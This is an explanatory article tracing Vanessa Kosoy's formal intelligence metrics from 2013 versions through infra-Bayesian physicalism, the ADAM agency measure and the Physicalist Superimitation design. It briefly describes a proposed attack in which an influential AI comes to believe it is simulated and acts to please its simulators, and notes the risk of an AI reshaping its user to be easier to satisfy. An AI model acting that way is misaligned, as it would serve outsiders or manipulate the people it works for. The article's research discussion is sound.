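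To score Q, take a hypothesis H about the universe and suppose that H produces Q. Increase the depth for as long as the supposition remains unrefuted, calculate the expected utility at the greatest such depth, and average over hypotheses:

I(Q) = E_H[E_max(U | "H produces Q")].

Unlike the 2013 criterion, this formula gives every program a score. The outer average keeps each hypothesis at its original weight, so a dull program can't raise the probability of unicorns. Because Ω runs the same calculation, the supposition also applies to its prediction, so one-boxing scores higher than two-boxing.

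The formula also assigns an expected utility to programs that H does not produce, but this value is sensible only if the consequences for U have shorter proofs than the proof that H does not produce the program. Kosoy noted that this condition holds in simple models of Newcomb's problem. If the refutation comes first and nothing about U is settled by then, each binary digit of U has probability 1/2, so the expected utility is 0.5. A program that would actually earn 0.1 could then be assigned a higher expected utility because it is easy to rule out.

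The February version also replaced the abrupt cut-off in the quasi-Solomonoff distribution. A hypothesis with a program of L bits that first violates D at time t(H) now gets a weight proportional to

2⁻ᴸ · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)).

With t = 1,000, a hypothesis that fails at step 100 keeps about 10% of its Solomonoff weight, and one that fails at step 1,000 keeps 63%. A commenter worried that a very simple hypothesis, such as a universe whose states are 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., could still dominate after failing at the first step. Kosoy replied that a large enough t suppresses such hypotheses, but t would have to be enormous. A hypothesis that fails at step 1 keeps about 1/t of its weight, so if its program is 1,000 bits shorter than that of the best hypothesis that obeys D, t must exceed roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to cancel the advantage.

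Kosoy conjectured that t has a critical value. Below it, an agent would trust its own mind too little to learn anything, and above it, each piece of knowledge would help the agent acquire more. The scores would change abruptly at that value, as in a phase transition.

The same post proposed a way around the degeneracy problem. The agent's machine is connected to a storage device containing a formula for U, and D does not specify which formula. A program now has to do well for whatever goal it finds there, so always printing 0 is no longer enough.

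### An ideal universe and a physical one

On 8 March 2014, Kosoy listed several faults in the February metric. It depended on t, and there was no easy way to set t. It also updated on D, although UDT is not supposed to update. This caused trouble in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have handed over the money. The metric handled the ordinary version of this problem, but not a version in which the agent doesn't exist in the universe where the coin fell the other way.

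The metric was also fragile. If an agent discovered even a small violation of D early in its history, it would lose all grounds for trusting its own mind. In Kosoy's example, D describes a human brain down to the level of particle physics, but the agent might discover that it is a computer simulation detailed only to the level of molecules. D would then be false, even though the agent's thinking would work as well as before.

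The replacement uses two universes. The machine obeys D forever in an "ideal" universe X, where no anvil can touch it. In the physical universe Y, it can melt or behave in ways D forbids, and only Y counts towards utility. With the symbols changed to match the earlier formulas, the score is

I(Q) = E_X[E_Y[E_logic(U(Y) | "X produces Q")] | X obeys D].

X comes from the Solomonoff distribution conditional on D, and Y comes from the unconditional Solomonoff distribution, so the metric needs neither t nor any updating about the physical world. X and Y do not interact, so supposing that X produces Q affects Y only logically, when Y contains a process similar enough to the one in X that their outputs are connected. Kosoy also changed the treatment of logical uncertainty, weighing proofs for and against a statement by their length.

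Using two universes removes the fragility, because evidence that D is false in Y does not affect X. However, U can no longer be defined in D's terms, and it must assign a value to every computable universe, including those with no floors or dirt. Kosoy admitted that the ontology problem had returned in a different form and sketched an answer for an agent that cares about patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The method is to fix a way of decoding any universe into a grid of cells, apply the original U to the cells that obey the rules of Life, and value the rest by a separate rule, such as giving them zero.

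### Trusting a successor

All of these versions measure a program from outside. Kosoy also wanted programs that reason by similar methods to score well, but Löb's theorem makes this difficult. It implies that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove in general that every statement it can prove is true. An AI that acts only on proofs therefore can't establish that a successor using the same system will act well, even though both apply the same standards.

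Kosoy described the difficulty in *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* (2014) and connected it to the anvil. A proof-based AI can't justify dodging a falling anvil by the good it would do later, because it can't prove that its later actions will be good. When a commenter objected that such an AI could not plan at all, Kosoy suggested letting it take the first step of any sequence of actions that it can prove good. The AI would then dodge an anvil that threatened a current plan, but still not because its survival is useful in general.

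That post proposed weighing evidence for and against statements, including evidence that other evidence exists. In April 2014 Kosoy tried adapting a method called parametric polymorphism. Each agent trusts proofs only up to a counter κ, which drops by one with every successor. An oracle tells the agent that κ exceeds any number it asks about. Kosoy proved that this lets an agent approve an endless line of successors, but no actual number could make all the oracle's answers true. Kosoy also did not fully understand what the method implied for the metric.

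### Reception

Readers found the posts hard to follow. Under the February 2014 post, one reader worked through the definition of the logical probabilities and concluded that it made every statement certain. Kosoy had to explain that the coin tosses range over whole assignments of truth values. A reader put off the 8 March post for days, even though it used their work, because it seemed to require memorising an alphabet of abbreviations. Kosoy's next version used no notation until the final formula. Another reader, who had not understood the metric posts, later praised a post on a related subject for its clarity.

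The main technical dispute was whether the February probabilities converge as the depth grows. A commenter argued that they do not, because at any depth there is a new, more complicated Y that has not yet appeared in a contradiction. Ruling out the case where Y and "Y implies X" are true but X is false then pushes the probability of X from 0.5 to about 0.57 again.

Kosoy replied with the example of a statement X that no axiom constrains. Every consistent assignment that makes X true has a mirror image that makes it false, so X should stay near 1/2 at every depth. This is a good answer for that case, because "Y implies not-X" produces a matching contradiction of about the same length, with the opposite effect. It does not settle the question for undecidable statements in general, and Kosoy had no proof either way. Kosoy added that the metric doesn't require such a proof if U is computable,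 since the digits of U are then decidable.

In March 2014, LessWrong users also debated, without reaching agreement, whether UDT had solved the problem of placing an agent in its world. One argued that reducing a problem to another that needs solving anyway counts as solving it. Another replied that the reduction covered a small part of the problem at best and led to another question UDT had not answered. Kosoy offered the new metric as a way to supply the account of logical suppositions that UDT lacked, and said that it gave input channels and other events in a machine's memory a similar status.

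Nate Soares took up the same problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), which does not cite Kosoy and describes naturalized induction as "not yet well understood". A footnote repeats Kosoy's 2013 complaint that Orseau and Ring leave ρ unspecified. Soares also gives an example that the Legg–Hutter measure can't represent. An agent can win ten prizes from a box by doing a long calculation, but the box destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gives off too much heat. Kosoy's metrics can in principle represent this, because the calculation is a physical event in the universe being scored.

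Soares announced the report on LessWrong under the username So8res, in a post also called *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), and put Kosoy's February 2014 post first in its list of further reading. But in the comments, Soares wrote that nobody yet knew how to define the naturalized metric that researchers wanted. Soares thought that with CDT or EDT it was easy to say what would happen if a machine ran a different program, but saw no way to do this with UDT without running into the usual problems about logical counterfactuals.

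## What the learning-theoretic agenda kept and changed

Much of the 2013 problem list reappears in the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that Kosoy set out in 2018. Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, partly so that researchers can prove that a given AI design pursues its user's goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the 2023 update, again starts from AIXI and names five key problems. Kosoy does not match these to the five faults listed in 2013, so the pairing below is an interpretation.

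| Fault in 2013 | Nearest key problem in 2023 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and verifiability | Computational resource constraints | The agent's beliefs must also be cheap enough to reason with |
| Duality | Cartesian privilege | The worry moves from damage to the agent to how it judges simplicity |
| Ontology | Value ontology | The designer's model should not limit what the agent can expect to see |
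| Degeneracy | Descriptive agent theory | The theory should find an agent's goal instead of taking it as given |
| None | Frequentist guarantees | The agent should learn to do well in each particular environment |

Kosoy still aims to account for computing limits, but with a different method. By 2023 Kosoy thought that imposing resource limits like those suggested in 2013 on an ordinary programming language typically produces agents that are computable but far too slow. Even a world of 20 objects with 10 possible states each has 10²⁰ states, too many to list. Kosoy therefore wants a new language for building large models from simple parts while keeping planning fast.

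The missing guarantees matter because every version of Kosoy's metric is an average. An agent can do well on average across computable worlds and badly in the one it inhabits. But guaranteeing good results in each world is hard. Suppose that in one world button A causes permanent misery and button B permanent bliss, and in another world the effects are swapped. No agent can learn which world it is in before it has to choose. Even without irreversible choices, learning can be slow. A 20-bit password takes only 20 bits to describe, but an agent guessing it needs about half a million tries on average.

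Kosoy now draws a different conclusion from evolution. In 2013 Kosoy inferred from natural selection that intelligence must be easy to measure. In the 2023 statement, Kosoy observes that selection tested humans on tasks like gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can write code and design rockets, and takes this as a hint that some general guarantee underlies intelligence. This is a better use of the example because it addresses why abilities selected in very few environments carried over to others.

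### Estimates under a time limit

Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, developed a general theory of time-limited, least-squares predictors like the U_T of 2013. Their opening example is a bet on whether the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is prime. The number settles the question, but nobody can factor it while walking down the street. Someone who knows how common primes are, and checks that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number, can still estimate a probability of about 22%. (It is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

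Let f(x) be the correct answer to question x, written as 1 or 0. An algorithm P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem size and, for every rival Q that meets the same condition,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε.

The allowance ε must shrink rapidly as the problem size grows. Average squared error is lowest when the answer matches the true probability. If 22% of similar numbers are prime, answering 0.22 gives an average squared error of about 0.17, while answering 0 gives 0.22 and answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

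Kosoy and Appel proved that these estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. For example, the estimates for two mutually exclusive events add up to an estimate for either one happening. They also proved that, for a suitable choice of ε, every problem has an estimator if the estimator is given a short hint for each problem size. The hint is the most accurate program within set limits on length and running time, which is almost the definition of U_T.

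If a computer can quickly generate sample questions with roughly correct answers, the estimator needs no hint. It tries all sufficiently short programs on the samples, picks the one with the smallest error and runs it on the new question.

Kosoy (2015) was proving theorems about "optimal predictor schemes" by September of that year. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the finished theory as a framework for logical uncertainty, the problem that U_T was meant to handle. The shared author, purpose and error measure make a connection likely but do not show that Kosoy derived the estimators from the 2013 predictors.

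The theory also moved away from the February 2014 metric, which gave probabilities to the sentences of a formal system. Kosoy and Appel doubted that this made sense for a sentence such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", because nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to settle.

The estimators alone do not fix the 2013 criterion. That criterion depends on what would happen if the universe produced a different program. The theorem on conditional probabilities applies only if the condition is not too rare, so it is of little use for programs that almost never arise.

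### From the anvil to a universe of computations

Duality and Cartesian privilege both come from placing the agent outside the world, but Kosoy arrived at them through different objections to AIXI. In 2013, Kosoy objected that nothing in AIXI's world could damage AIXI. In 2023, Kosoy objected that AIXI judges a theory's simplicity by how briefly it predicts AIXI's own observations. Physicists instead call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are short. Equations that directly predicted the colour at each point on a physicist's retina would be very complicated.

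*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* traces this problem to an attack on AI systems proposed by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. An influential AI gives hypothetical outsiders a reason to simulate it. If it measures simplicity from its own viewpoint, it may conclude that it lives in such a simulation and act to please whoever runs it. A less influential person nearby who reasoned the same way would give that hypothesis much less weight, so the two could share nearly all their evidence and still disagree about what kind of universe they inhabit.

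Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), later renamed Formal Computational Realism. Its hypotheses describe the physical universe together with the results of computations, and they give no special place to an agent's inputs and outputs. A mathematical rule then determines which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if its physical state depends on the result. A calculator multiplying 271 by 28,099 counts because a different product would change the display, while a random number painted on a wall doesn't, even if it is the right product. The agent is itself a computation, and it matters wherever the universe runs it.

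An "infra-Bayesian" hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. The constraint models of 2013 also left probabilities unspecified. Kosoy handled this with the Solomonoff distribution in 2013 and by assuming the worst case in the later theory.

A designer using physicalism does not have to supply the D and t behind a quasi-Solomonoff distribution, or say where in the universe to look for the program. Which Newcomb problems an agent handles well therefore no longer depends on the choice of t. Utility also depends on which computations run. Agents with different sensors can share this description of the world, so it offers a possible answer to the ontology problem.

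The original theory imposed a constraint that Kosoy called the monotonicity principle. An agent could not assign negative value to the running of a computation, so it could not object to a simulation of someone in pain. Kosoy found this constraint "bizarre" and considered it by far the framework's biggest problem, but has since said that a proposed solution seems satisfactory.

### Working backwards to a person's goals

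The April 2013 post on the metatickle metric also reversed the problem. Instead of looking for the most intelligent agent for a given U, it asked which U would make a given person, Alice, look intelligent. Kosoy started with a distribution over all utility functions that a program can compute, and updated it on the assumption that a process of strength β had selected Alice for intelligence in pursuing U. The estimate of Alice's goals is the average that results:

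U*(Alice) = E[U | a process of strength β selected Alice for pursuing U].

An infinitely strong process would have made Alice a perfect optimiser, which no human is. Kosoy therefore needed a finite β but had no clear way to set it, and suggested a prior over its values.

Kosoy returned to the idea in a debate with Christiano on the Alignment Forum. Kosoy expected to have a rigorous updateless intelligence metric soon and proposed using it to ask for which utility functions U a given agent scores highly. In this case, the proposal explicitly builds on the earlier metrics.

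Christiano doubted that the method would recover what people want. He gave the example of a committee, for which the right answer seems to be a fair compromise among its members. Kosoy replied that if the committee already chose efficiently, so that no member could gain without another losing, the inferred U would be a weighted average of the members' goals. Christiano objected that this assumed away the difficulty, because real committees have not reached an efficient compromise.

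Kosoy then modelled irrationality as a lack of thinking time combined with poor initial beliefs about logical facts. In Kosoy's example, a patient starts out 90% sure that homeopathy works and takes a homeopathic pill when there is no time to think. With enough time, the patient could work out what a controlled trial implies and would take the conventional pill. The inferred U should therefore favour whichever pill works. But Kosoy admitted that one might be able to explain almost any behaviour this way by choosing both the person's goals and their initial beliefs to fit it.

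Christiano's practical objection was to Kosoy's plan to train the inference procedure on simulated agents with known goals and then apply it to humans. Christiano expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could simulate agents that resembled humans closely enough. Kosoy replied that the simulated agents only needed to match the AI's own model of a human. Christiano said even that was demanding, because an AI can check that a person has solved a Sudoku without being able to solve it the same way.

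Kosoy proposed giving the simulated person a hidden answer sheet, since whoever generates a puzzle can start from its solution. This works for Sudoku. Christiano replied that for some random logic puzzles, an instance built around a solution looks different from a naturally occurring one. Kosoy had no general answer, but doubted that an AI could learn to use models of people that nobody could sample. If it could, Kosoy thought the same ability might also help it infer those people's goals.

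Christiano's case seems stronger as a forecast of what engineers could build, but it does not show that a person's goals lack a mathematical definition. Kosoy was mainly concerned with whether such a definition exists. Jessica Taylor, another participant, took a similar position. Taylor thought a theory of values for agents with limited computing power was useful, but expected that turning it into a robust way of inferring human values would take much more work.

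### ADAM

The 2023 statement defines a measure that looks for the goal itself. Kosoy called it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It scores a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations. Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes something. The score is

g(π) = sup over U, M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

Here U is a computable utility function and M is a universal computer that defines a Solomonoff distribution. The minimum is over every policy π′ with at least as much expected U as π under that distribution. "Sup" means the highest value that any choice of U and M reaches or approaches.

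In other words, ADAM tries every goal and set of prior beliefs that might explain a policy. An explanation scores well if only long programs can pursue the goal as effectively, and it loses a point for every bit needed to state the goal and beliefs. These invented numbers show the effect:

| Policy | Proposed goal | Shortest program that does as well | Bits to state goal and M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
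| Always play 0 | Play 0 often | 10 bits | 20 | −10 |
| Follow a random table | Follow exactly this table | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 | About 0 |
| Pursue a demanding goal well | The demanding goal | 20,000 bits | 1,000 | 19,000 |

This addresses the degeneracy problem, since a program that always plays 0 can no longer tie with AIXI, whose score is infinite. A computable policy cannot score much more than its own length, because the policy is itself one of the programs that perform at least as well. Unlike with the Legg–Hutter measure, changing the reference machine used to measure K shifts every score by at most a constant.

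The random table illustrates an old objection to inferring goals from behaviour. Any policy is perfectly rational if the goal is to follow that policy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal a utility function. Kosoy disagrees, because stating such an artificial goal takes about as many bits as stating the policy, and the two lengths cancel. Kosoy also conjectured that programs that generate policies at random rarely produce high scores by luck.

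A commenter pointed out that some powerful optimisers could score low. An approximation to AIXI needs a general search routine, a goal and a number n that sets how thoroughly it searches. Suppose these take 10,000, 1,000 and 50 bits. Fifty bits can specify an astronomically large n, so the program could be an extremely capable optimiser, but its score for its own goal is at most about 11,050 − 1,000, or 10,050. The commenter argued, heuristically and without a proof, that other goals probably give no higher score, because the same routine aimed at one of them should optimise for it at least as well.

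Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said it was why ADAM without computing limits could only be a toy model. A realistic version would replace K with a measure of complexity that accounts for running time. The objection is serious because it affects ordinary programs too. A fast program that finds forced mates in chess gets little credit for that goal, because an exhaustive search also finds them and its code is barely longer than the rules of chess. ADAM removes the degeneracy fault but still has the efficiency fault of the 2013 metric.

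Direction 17.5 of the statement, on inferring a goal, contained an error. Kosoy had conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the two must be locally equivalent, meaning that around any possible history, one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A commenter asked whether someone could change a utility function in a situation that the best policy never reaches. In Go, for example, a strange losing position might be worth −1.01 instead of −1 without changing the winning strategy.

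Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was "obviously false", because a policy remains optimal if U is set to zero after any action the policy never takes. Kosoy thought a revised version might still hold. The error matters in practice because a more capable AI acting for a person would have options the person never took, and the person's choices may be little evidence of how good the outcomes of those options are.

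Even a correct version would leave some ambiguity if the agent's prior beliefs were also unknown. Someone who ignores a possible disaster may think it impossible or may not care about it, and can behave the same way in either case.

### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's proposed use for these tools is Physicalist Superimitation, an informal design for an AI that pursues a person's goals more effectively than the person can. Kosoy later renamed it Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would

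1. use physicalism to find which computations are running, and ADAM to find which of them are agents;
2. identify the user among these agents, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one;
3. infer the user's utility function.

The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using each user's goals in the hypothesis where that user appears.

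To identify the user, Kosoy imagined an AI that starts up in a room with one person. The person sees everything the AI outputs, and the AI sees the person through a camera, so each affects the other more quickly and directly than anyone else does. The AI would infer goals only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the user into someone easier to satisfy.

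The 2013 problem with β has a close parallel here. The AI can presumably infer a person's goals almost perfectly only if the person is almost perfectly rational, and such a person needs no help. With an ordinary person, mistakes in the inferred goals might cancel the benefit of pursuing them more effectively. Kosoy prefers to address this by giving the AI faster or more powerful hardware, which lets it do better than the person by thinking more but does not remove the errors in the inferred goals.

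In the 2023 statement, Kosoy does not present the design as a development of the April 2013 proposal, although both infer an agent's goal from what it is good at pursuing. Kosoy also treats the design as secondary, and considers the case for a general theory of agents much stronger than the case for this particular use of it.

Around the start of 2025, Kosoy listed the work that had followed the 2023 statement. The list included the proposed solution to monotonicity and ongoing research on goals that depend on things an agent cannot observe, but no new results on ADAM. The LessWrong user Diffractor had also made substantial progress on infra-Bayesian regret bounds, which limit how much an agent loses while it learns. These bounds apply even when none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes the world. They guarantee something about learning in a particular environment, which is part of what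 the 2013 post lacked, but they do not rank agents by intelligence or identify their goals.
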